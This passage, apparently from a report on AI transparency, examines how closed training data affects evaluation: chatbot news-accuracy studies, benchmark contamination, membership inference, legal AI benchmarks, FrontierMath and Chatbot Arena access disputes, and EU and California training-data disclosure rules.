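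Users may care more about whether an answer is right than where it comes from. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of six AI systems with web search. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They put each question to all six systems, for a total of 12,600 answers. A system could get a question right without citing the BBC.

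| System | Correct answers | Answers that cited the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 0% |

Claude never cited the BBC but answered nine out of ten questions about its articles correctly. News outlets copy one another quickly, and most of the facts were evidently available elsewhere within a day. Grok was more accurate and cited the BBC far more often, but the BBC may not be why it was more accurate, because the systems also use different search tools. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok's citations may come from more permissive crawling. Two Gemini models answered 95.6% and 93.7% of questions correctly, but they cite pages through redirect links, which makes their sources hard to analyse automatically.

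The scores would be lower in ordinary use, where people ask open questions without giving the system five possible answers to look for. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options on a later day, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average. The BBC is also unusually prominent, and other outlets are more likely to repeat its stories than those of a small local paper.

Most errors came from retrieval. In 39% of them, the system failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it found a different source with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources put the figure at 10–12%. An answer based on the English sources counts as wrong in this test, although the BBC's figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

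Accuracy was lowest for Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other languages. When the systems answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Many of their failures concerned village events or statements by people whom the English-language press rarely covers. Access to a particular outlet matters most for such facts. However, Suzgun and colleagues mainly blame poor search in Hindi, and access rules may play only a small part.

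In the same study, the systems' sources differed much more than the leading systems' scores did. Claude cited no Guardian articles in four of the six languages, while GPT-4o mini often relied on Al Jazeera for Arabic questions. Blocks and licences can therefore change which outlets a person sees without changing many of the basic facts. They could have a larger effect on explanation and opinion, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

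### Citations and knowledge

A citation shows which page a product displayed with an answer, but not what the underlying model learned in training. The absence of BBC links in ChatGPT, for instance, doesn't mean OpenAI's models never trained on BBC articles. ChatGPT could also cite the Guardian every day even if the model had learned nothing from Guardian articles.

Bridgman and Owen switched off web search to try to test the models' knowledge separately. They tested eight models, a cheaper one and a more advanced one from each of the four developers, by giving them short descriptions of 2,267 Canadian news stories from January 2024 to February 2026 and asking about them. For stories from before a model's training ended, about three-quarters of the answers showed at least partial knowledge. For later stories, only 11% of the cheaper models' answers and 7% of the advanced models' answers were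 accurate, and some of those were probably made up and right by luck. The drop suggests that the models learned about the earlier events in training, even though no Canadian publisher had sold the developers a licence.

Bridgman and Owen think Canadian journalism is the most plausible main source of this knowledge, but they accept that they can't distinguish it from news agencies, Wikipedia or other public text about the same events. The answers offer little help, because 92% of those that showed knowledge named no source. The test used only stories from national outlets, so it can't show whether models learn what a local newspaper reports.

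AI systems can answer some questions correctly without having learned the facts. With search switched off, the systems Suzgun and colleagues tested still got 51–61% of the BBC questions right, although the events happened after their training. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the systems must have inferred many answers from the wording and from older information.

Citations don't guarantee a good answer either. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and ranked fifth of six models in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one least often, in 85%, and ranked third. A model may produce a fact from its training data and add a link afterwards, or find the right page and report its contents incorrectly. Researchers would need the product's retrieval records and the model's training corpus to learn whether a particular fact came from a licensed archive, a free copy or another publisher's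 report.

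## How closed data affects independent evaluation

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data usually judge the model by its test score, which estimates its breadth of knowledge, or some skill, from a sample of questions. The gap between two models' scores is often the only public measure of how much they differ. Closed data can make both measures less accurate without changing what any model knows.

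### Questions the model has already seen

The best-known distortion is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model trained on 15% of the questions in a test. It answers 95% of those correctly and 60% of the rest, so its score in per cent is

$$0.15 \times 95 + 0.85 \times 60 = 65.25.$$

Suppose a model has seen some of a test's questions and would score 60% on the unseen ones alone. The seen questions raise its overall score, so it ranks above a rival that has seen none of the test and scores 63%, even though the rival is better at the subject.

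An evaluator with access to the training corpus could search it for the test questions, drop any that turn up and report the score on the rest, which is 60%. This assumes the seen questions are no easier than the others. Without access, the evaluator has only the overall score of 65.25%, which could equally come from a model that has seen none of the questions or from one that has seen 30% of them and can answer only 52.5% of the rest.

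If a model learned who won a local election from a licensed newspaper archive, a test should give it credit for knowing the fact rather than treat it as contamination. Contamination occurs when the training corpus contains the test itself. A test's few hundred questions are meant to represent thousands of others, so a model that has already seen them can score higher than its broader knowledge warrants.

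An exclusive deal could contaminate a test for only one model. If a textbook publisher licensed its exercises to one developer, and a test included exercises from the same book, that developer's model would gain a lead that outsiders could easily mistake for greater knowledge.

### Looking for traces of training

Testers use membership inference to try to work out from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training corpus. They give the model the text and calculate the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it trains on, so the simplest method is to classify a text as seen if its loss is below a threshold. Many commercial products don't reveal these probabilities, so testers can't use even this method on them.

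A text can also have a low loss because it is predictable. A model that has never seen a particular lease may still predict it well, since leases share much of their wording. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, therefore compare the loss with the model's own uncertainty:

$$S = L - \lambda H,$$

where $H$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and two texts both have a loss of 2. If the entropy is 1.9 for one text and 2.8 for the other, their scores are 0.1 and −0.8. The text with the lower score is more likely to have been in the corpus, because the model predicted it well despite being unsure what would come next.

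Researchers usually measure the accuracy of these methods by the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Ke and colleagues improved the average AUC by up to 3.5%, but one of their benchmarks, WikiMIA, is seriously flawed. It treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as seen and articles from after the start of 2023 as unseen, so a method can do well by recognising an article's date.

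*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) demonstrated this with a classifier that only counts words, without using the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, far better than the best real method on that benchmark.

Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from open models whose developers had published the training text and its order. They took each model partway through training and treated the text before that point as seen and the text after it as unseen. The developers had shuffled the text, so the two groups did not differ in date or style. Six published methods for telling seen text from unseen scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and none was significantly better than chance.

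In that study's best single result, the method found 2.5% of the seen texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen ones. If the test in the example had 1,000 questions, a method this accurate would find about four of the 150 seen questions and wrongly flag eight or nine of the other 850. Removing the flagged questions would hardly change the score.

Methods that use more computing power do somewhat better. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models on random halves of their text collections, so that some models had trained on each text and others had not. They could then check which group a target model's response to the text more closely resembled. For models trained in the usual way, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest, with a billion weights,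 it was 0.55. Nobody outside a leading laboratory could afford to do this for a leading model.

Some kinds of training are easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model on each text twice instead of once, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74, so test questions copied across many websites may be easier to detect. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that most detection methods worked considerably better on computer code from GitHub than on other text. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) adds that the methods are much more effective on text used for fine-tuning than on text from the main training stage.

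*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that even a much better method could not provide this proof. Testers would need to know how often the method would flag a text if the model had not trained on it. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model without the text, which only the developer can do. Testers instead compare the text with newer material, but a difference in the results could then come from the texts' dates rather than from training.

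Testing many texts together is more promising. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes recent work that adds up the weak signals from a whole dataset. More simply, a benchmark's creators can withhold a random part of their questions. If a model scores clearly higher on the published questions than on the withheld ones, it has probably trained on some of them. This comparison doesn't require access to the model's probabilities or training corpus, but the withheld questions have to stay secret.

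### Tests of legal research tools

Contamination is less of a concern for a product that looks up its answers, because a tester can always ask about something new. But the tester needs access to both the product and the documents it cites.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a Stanford study, tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which both own large legal databases. Each tool gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. This was better than GPT-4 without a legal database, but LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" citations. Evaluators have to open the cited document to check whether it supports an answer. They can read most American court decisions for free, but they need a subscription to read Thomson Reuters' Practical Law guides.

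Thomson Reuters at first refused to let the team use its main research tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, so the team tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the guides. LexisNexis advertised in a headline that the Stanford study had found Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of its competitor's product. Thomson Reuters objected that the team had tested the wrong tool for general legal research. It then granted access to Westlaw's tool, which had the highest error rate of the legal research tools in the revised study, though lower than GPT-4's.

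Thomson Reuters was right that the first comparison was unfair to it, but its own refusal to give researchers access to the product had caused the problem. The company could also correct the record by granting access, an option researchers don't have.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, has since run larger comparisons in which each vendor chooses whether to take part. Its February 2025 report covered seven kinds of legal work, such as summarising documents, and compared the products with human lawyers. Its October 2025 report covered legal research, with 200 questions about American law.

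| Vendor | February 2025, seven legal tasks | October 2025, legal research |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Entered four tasks | Did not opt in |
| LexisNexis | Withdrew after initial testing | Did not opt in |
| vLex | Took part | Agreed, then withdrew before publication |
| Harvey, Vecflow | Took part | Not among those tested |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage | Not among those tested | Took part |

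According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, LexisNexis originally stayed in the study for legal research, which Vals AI had postponed to the later report. Some vendors complained in February that they hadn't known about the study. Vals AI then publicly invited vendors to take part, as LawNext's *Vals AI Issues Open Call for Vendors to Participate* (2025) reported, so a lack of invitation probably doesn't explain why the large companies were missing in October.

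Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis gave no reason. vLex said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. That may be true, and withdrawing doesn't prove that a product did badly, but vendors have an incentive to enter tests they expect to win. Thomson Reuters calls independent benchmarking "crucial" in *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* and cites the February study, where it had the highest average score across the tasks it entered.

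The October report can't show how much a large private database improves legal answers, because the three companies with the largest research platforms were absent. ChatGPT, a general product, also outperformed the lawyers on accuracy, which gives some reason to doubt that such a database is a decisive advantage. A direct comparison with Westlaw or Lexis on the same 200 questions would be much more informative.

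### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A developer can also have exclusive access to the test. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. It kept nearly all the problems private so that models couldn't train on them. The next month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model.

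OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Its contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing this without permission, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was still preparing to withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

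In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the FrontierMath problems. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by using the problems to choose between versions of a model or to decide what kinds of mathematics the model should practise. OpenAI also tested its o3 model on FrontierMath itself, using a smaller set of problems than Epoch AI later used, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

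Withheld solutions have since made it possible to check whether OpenAI's access affects its models' results. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* groups the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro by what the company could see. Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems.

| Problems | What OpenAI could see | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| 237 in Tiers 1–3 | Problems and solutions | 52% |
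| 53 in Tiers 1–3 | Problems only | 42% |
| 28 in Tier 4 | Problems and solutions | 25% |
| 20 in Tier 4 | Neither | 55% |

Neither gap is statistically significant. The Tier 4 result is the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 18% on the problems OpenAI had and 50% on the others. The Tier 4 problems withheld from OpenAI may just be easier.

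In Tiers 1–3, the model scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 whose solutions were withheld, as would be expected if access had helped. If access explained the whole gap, the model's overall score of 50% would be eight points too high. With only 53 withheld solutions, a gap smaller than about 15 points can't be distinguished from chance, so the check could miss an advantage large enough to change a ranking. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a modest benefit.

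Secrecy also made errors in FrontierMath harder to find. Public tests contain errors too, but many more people can look for them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the revised set.

Epoch AI has since shown that a developer can pay for a test without controlling it. xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, but Epoch AI did not sign a confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result.

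### Who receives the data from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. New prompts arrive constantly, so no model can memorise the whole test beforehand. But developers that run their own models receive the prompts sent to those models and can train on these prompts before the next round of votes.

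*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena contests, with 243 models from 42 developers. It estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena showed a model from Google or OpenAI in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the small developer Reka.

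Old prompts are useful because users submit some of them again. Of the prompts that Cohere, another developer, received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-weight model on different mixtures of data and compared their answers with those of a similar-sized Llama model. An AI model judged the answers to ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site.

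| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate without making it more knowledgeable. Unequal access to this data could therefore make differences in models' breadth of knowledge look larger on the leaderboard than they are.

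Arena replied that ArenaHard has no human voters and doesn't represent the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings correlate very closely with Arena's, but that correlation was measured on ordinary models and might be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena-style prompts. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, though the size of the gain on the live site is uncertain.

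The study's other main criticism is of private testing. Meta tested 27 unreleased versions on the site before launching Llama 4, and a developer could publish only the score of the version it chose. Even identical models get slightly different scores, so the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If the random error has a standard deviation of five points, the highest score among 50 identical models will be about 11 points too high on average.

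Arena, too, estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests, and says it disappears as new votes come in. Arena dismissed the study's much larger estimate, of up to 100 points, because it came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. This criticism seems right about luck. But real versions of a model also differ in quality and style, so a company that can try 27 of them will probably find one that voters particularly like, and new votes won't remove that advantage.

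Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. It also says that any developer may test several versions and that its policy has been public since March 2024. Its first response did not convince the programmer Simon Willison, and did not address hiding weaker scores. Arena has promised to label some scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive, but only for developers that test more than ten versions at once.

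Part of the dispute was about definitions. Arena objected to a claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data, and put the figure at 40.9%. The study counts fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight ones, at 29.7%. Together they make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena did not list the estimates for OpenAI and Google among the errors. Arena says it shows the best models more often to please users, and that the biggest laboratories tend to have several of them.

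Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several researchers behind the study work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena needs people to trust its rankings. Arena, then called LMArena, said in its policy that anyone could audit the leaderboard from released data. But Singh and colleagues had to collect contests from the site themselves to find the private model versions.

### When secrecy helps

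Evaluators have a good reason to keep test questions private. Once a test is on the web, crawlers copy it and later models may train on it, whether or not their developers intend this. Whether keeping the questions private is fair depends on who holds them. No model has an advantage if a neutral evaluator withholds them from every developer. But if one of the companies being tested has them, the others face a harder test, and the public has to trust that company's promises about how it uses them.

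A neutral evaluator needn't keep test problems secret for long. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, tested five AI systems on ten research problems between 2 and 5 October 2026. Thirty reviewers graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. On 14 October the project published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the reviewers' reports and the system logs, so anyone can now look for mistakes in the grading. The drawback is that the project has to find new problems and reviewers for each round.

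Testing a closed model also reveals the questions to its developer, since the model usually runs on the developer's own servers. An evaluator can avoid this with an open-weight model, as Epoch AI did when it ran DeepSeek's V3.2 through another hosting company for data security. With a closed model, the evaluator can keep the answers secret but has to either trust the developer not to save the questions or write new ones for the next test.

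Testing models on unsolved problems partly avoids this problem, because no sponsor can have the answers. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026 and required models to prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that contamination remains possible, because a solution may already exist somewhere in the literature. In a similar case, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

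Testing AI products on facts in a private archive requires someone who knows the right answers. A neutral evaluator could get permission to read the archive, write new questions about it, test every product within a few days, and then publish the questions, answers and results. The owner would reveal only a few hundred facts. Vendors would also have to let the evaluator test their products, but the three largest legal research companies did not take part in the October 2025 study.

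## Who can inspect training data

A neutral evaluator can test whether an AI product can answer questions about the contents of a private archive. But someone has to inspect the training corpus to find out whether the developer trained on that archive or found the same facts elsewhere. Outsiders can inspect all or part of a corpus in four main ways.

| Access | Who gets it | What they see | What they may publish |
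|---|---|---|---|
| Public summaries | Anyone | Broad categories and a few dataset names | Anything |
| Court-ordered inspection | One side's lawyers and approved experts | The corpus, through agreed searches | Only what the court allows into the public record |
| Research access under EU law | Approved researchers, and some others for public data | Platform data such as posts, but seldom a training corpus | Findings, within privacy and confidentiality rules |
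| Open corpora | Anyone | The whole corpus | Findings, and extracts where copyright permits |

None of them measures the breadth of a model's knowledge. But someone who could inspect several developers' corpora could measure how much their data differs, and so how far exclusive data could make their models differ.

### What the EU asks developers to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train each general-purpose model they put on the EU market. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 and also covers free, open models. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before it took effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must fill in, which requires much more detail about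 some sources than others.

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning over 3% of the public data of its type |
| Crawled websites | The crawlers, the dates and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Data licensed by rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
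| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and which products it came from |

A developer that has licensed one local newspaper and a developer that has licensed every large American publisher would give the same answers on the form, "yes" and "text". The form has no questions about who the owners are, how much they supplied, whether any licence is exclusive, or the proportions of different sources. Developers choose one of three ranges for the total amount of text. The highest is anything over 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Llama 3 (15 trillion) and Qwen3 (36 trillion).

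The Commission asks for little information about licences because the owners signed them and already know about them. This makes sense for helping owners enforce their copyright, but the Commission also wants the summaries to help researchers and make markets more competitive. Researchers and rival developers didn't sign the licences, so they don't have the information that owners already have.

The compulsory part of the form does not cover retrieval unless the model also learns from what it retrieves. Anthropic's licence for Associated Press election data seems to cover only retrieval, so it would not have to appear. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling for broad ranges when the group had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Precise figures would have helped outsiders compare corpora, but without owners'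 names they would still reveal little about exclusivity.

### What developers have published

The Commission couldn't enforce the duty in the first year it applied, and most large developers did very little to comply. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and graded all five against up to 242 criteria.

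The Swiss Apertus models had the best summary. Bria AI, which trains its image generators only on licensed data, also did well, scoring 100% for its section on private datasets. The form requires so little detail about licensed data that Bria could get full marks without telling readers whose work it had used. A high grade is therefore a good sign that a developer filled in the form well, but outsiders may still learn little about its licences.

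The large developers published their summaries in 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl. The Commission's form lets developers answer only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether they have commercial licences with rights holders, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it. OpenAI explains that it has "broad partnerships" that may include the right to display partners' content or access to non-public material such as archives. It doesn't name any partners, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on the News Corp archive.

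In the part of the form meant for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of website, such as patent repositories and legal resources. It also says its crawled data starts in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. The date may refer to the age of the pages or to crawls that OpenAI got from someone else, but OpenAI doesn't explain it in the summary.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers a whole family of models. It describes both the public datasets and the websites Google crawls as coming from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Under users' data, it gives chats with Gemini apps as an example and doesn't mention YouTube, the source that would interest Google's competitors most. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* confirms that the training data included commercially licensed material but doesn't name its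 owners. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is slightly more specific about public data, naming Common Crawl and datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face.

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab have continued to grade the summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that they had found 39 summaries when enforcement began, none of which listed the particular websites the developer crawled. They also had trouble finding the documents, some of which developers had put on help pages far from the models they described. The section on private datasets had the lowest transparency score, about 35%, in the lab's evaluation of an earlier OpenAI summary, *GPT-5.5* (2026).

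By early December 2026 the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries the lab had found and 46 more models it thought needed one. The count of 46 may be too high. For instance, it includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Google's summary for a family of models names that model. The lab objects to family summaries because the models may have different training data, and the Commission allows one summary for several models only if its contents would be identical for each.

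### Enforcement in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A later law postponed other parts of the AI Act but did not change this date, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of those developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

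The AI Accountability Lab's tracker cites a Euractiv report that the office is investigating whether the summaries comply. No fine over a summary seems to be public so far. The office may also address other issues before training data. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected it to begin with safety and security, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July.

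Even strict enforcement would leave licences mostly hidden, because the office couldn't use the current form to make OpenAI name its licensors. It could make OpenAI choose between "yes" and "no" and list the domains it crawls, which would help a website owner who wants to know whether OpenAI copied the site. The office doesn't check whether a developer used a particular work.

### California's law and the Transparency Index

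California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, looks more demanding on this point. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources or owners and whether they bought or licensed it. But the law doesn't define how detailed the summary must be, and it sets no penalty of its own.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and covers all of the company's systems. It mentions public data, data from users and contractors, synthetic data, and data "that we partner with third parties to access", but names no dataset or owner. It says OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018, which is hard to reconcile with the 2013 date in OpenAI's European summary.

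xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not identified anything about its datasets that clearly deserved protection as a trade secret. If a summary as vague as OpenAI's is enough, the law reveals very little that a competitor could use. If California insists on owners' names, xAI's argument becomes stronger, but so does the public benefit.

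Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers on both voluntary and legally required disclosures. In its December 2025 edition, companies averaged about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, partly because the questions changed. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

The index awards one point for each of its 100 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic got the point for disclosing how it acquires data with a passage that lists public web pages, "non-public data from third parties", contractors' work, users' data and data Anthropic generated itself. A company can therefore earn a point for data by naming its methods without naming its suppliers. IBM scored much higher, with 95 points overall. It was the only company to describe its data in enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct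 it, and the only one to give outsiders such as auditors access to it.

### Inspection in New York Times v. OpenAI

A court can make a developer show much more, but to far fewer people. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its lawyers wanted to know which of its articles OpenAI had trained on. OpenAI let lawyers and experts for the Times and the Daily News search the corpora for their clients' work, but didn't give them a copy. For the searches, it set up virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger system.

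A group of book authors had agreed on an inspection procedure with OpenAI in a parallel case, which later moved to the same New York court. Their reviewers had to sign a confidentiality agreement and use a computer with no internet connection in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office. They couldn't bring in phones or cameras. They could take notes but not copy training text into them.

Searching trillions of tokens under such conditions is slow. By late November 2024, the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching. They then told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers couldn't use it to show where OpenAI had used their articles. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI replied that the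 newspapers had asked for the change that caused the problem, and that there was no reason to think any files were lost.

The newspapers argued that OpenAI was in a better position than they were to search its datasets. That is probably true, since OpenAI knows how it stored and filtered the text. But the newspapers would then have had to trust the company they were suing to search thoroughly, and independent inspection is meant to avoid relying on that trust.

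Lawyers who inspect training data in a publisher's lawsuit look for their own clients' articles. They have no reason to work out what share of the corpus came from Reddit or whether it includes another publisher's archive. They also can't publish what they find unless it enters the public record, and a judge may keep confidential parts of a filing sealed. A settlement can also end the case before much becomes public.

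Some important facts come out in court. In a copyright case against Anthropic, Judge Alsup's June 2025 ruling revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, which no public summary had disclosed. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In the OpenAI case, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. These may show how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, but they can't show which archives OpenAI trained on, because they are records of ChatGPT's output.

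### Researchers' access to platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data held by very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Approved researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. A wider group, including some non-profit organisations, can request data that is publicly accessible on the platform.

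In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2025) compared access to four platforms from 2018 to 2024, using the platforms' policies, technical documentation and researchers' published accounts. They rated each platform on eight requirements.

| | X | Reddit | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for independent researchers | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Data for assessing systemic risks | Low | Low | None | Low |
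| Transparent application process | Non-compliant | Partial | Non-compliant | Partial |
| Historical data | Non-compliant | Non-compliant | Non-compliant | Non-compliant |
| Cost to academics in 2024 | $100–5,000 a month | $0.24 per 1,000 requests | Case by case | Free with approval |

All four platforms gave commercial partners extensive access. Burnat and Davidson conclude that the platforms use privacy selectively to refuse researchers. The difference in access supports this to some extent, although a company can impose stricter contracts on a few large customers than on hundreds of university teams. Cost may not be the main obstacle at Reddit, where 50 million requests would cost a researcher about $12,000, compared with the $60 million a year that Google pays. Reddit also limits who can apply and how much they can retrieve.

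The ratings are more useful as a description of practical access than as a judgment of legal compliance. Reddit is not one of the services the EU has designated as very large, so Article 40 doesn't apply to it. Some of the labels also match the law only loosely. For example, Burnat and Davidson treat Article 40(6) as a requirement for historical data, but it concerns the alternatives a platform must propose when it objects to a request. The procedure for approving researchers' requests for non-public data only began in October 2025, after their study period. Enforcement has since become more serious, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

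Researchers can seldom use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act to inspect a training corpus. A researcher might obtain a large sample of X posts, some of which xAI probably used to train Grok, but the sample wouldn't show which posts xAI kept, how often it repeated them or what else it trained on. The researcher could request those records if they were relevant to a systemic risk, but the platform could object that the request would expose confidential information or that it doesn't hold the data. The second objection would be more plausible where a separate company trains the model.

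AI assistants are easier to bring under the law when they are part of a designated service. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok's use on X in January 2026, and Google's AI Overviews appear in a designated search engine. A standalone assistant must itself qualify as a platform or search engine. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold for designation. However, designating a search feature gives researchers a claim to data about how it works and what risks it creates, but not to the model's whole training corpus.

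Researchers can also study platforms without permission by collecting public pages. This is becoming harder because platforms can't easily tell researchers from AI companies. *AI Companies Threaten Independent Social Media Research* (McGrady, Zuckerman and Zheng, 2025) describes how YouTube blocked the computers that the team at the University of Massachusetts used to download random samples of videos. The team had used such samples to estimate that YouTube held about 15 billion videos, a number Google doesn't publish. NVIDIA had used the same downloading tool as the team to collect training data.

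Official access can also mislead researchers. McGrady and his colleagues were suspicious of published research in which well over half of all TikTok videos appeared to have been posted on a Saturday. TikTok staff told them that the company's research service covers only part of the platform's data. A researcher who can't collect an independent sample may be unable to notice such an error.

### OLMo and tracing an answer to its source

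The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the training text, weights and code of its OLMo language models. Anyone can download the text, count how many documents mention a fact and see which websites those documents came from. Researchers can also check directly whether the text contains questions from the tests used to evaluate the models.

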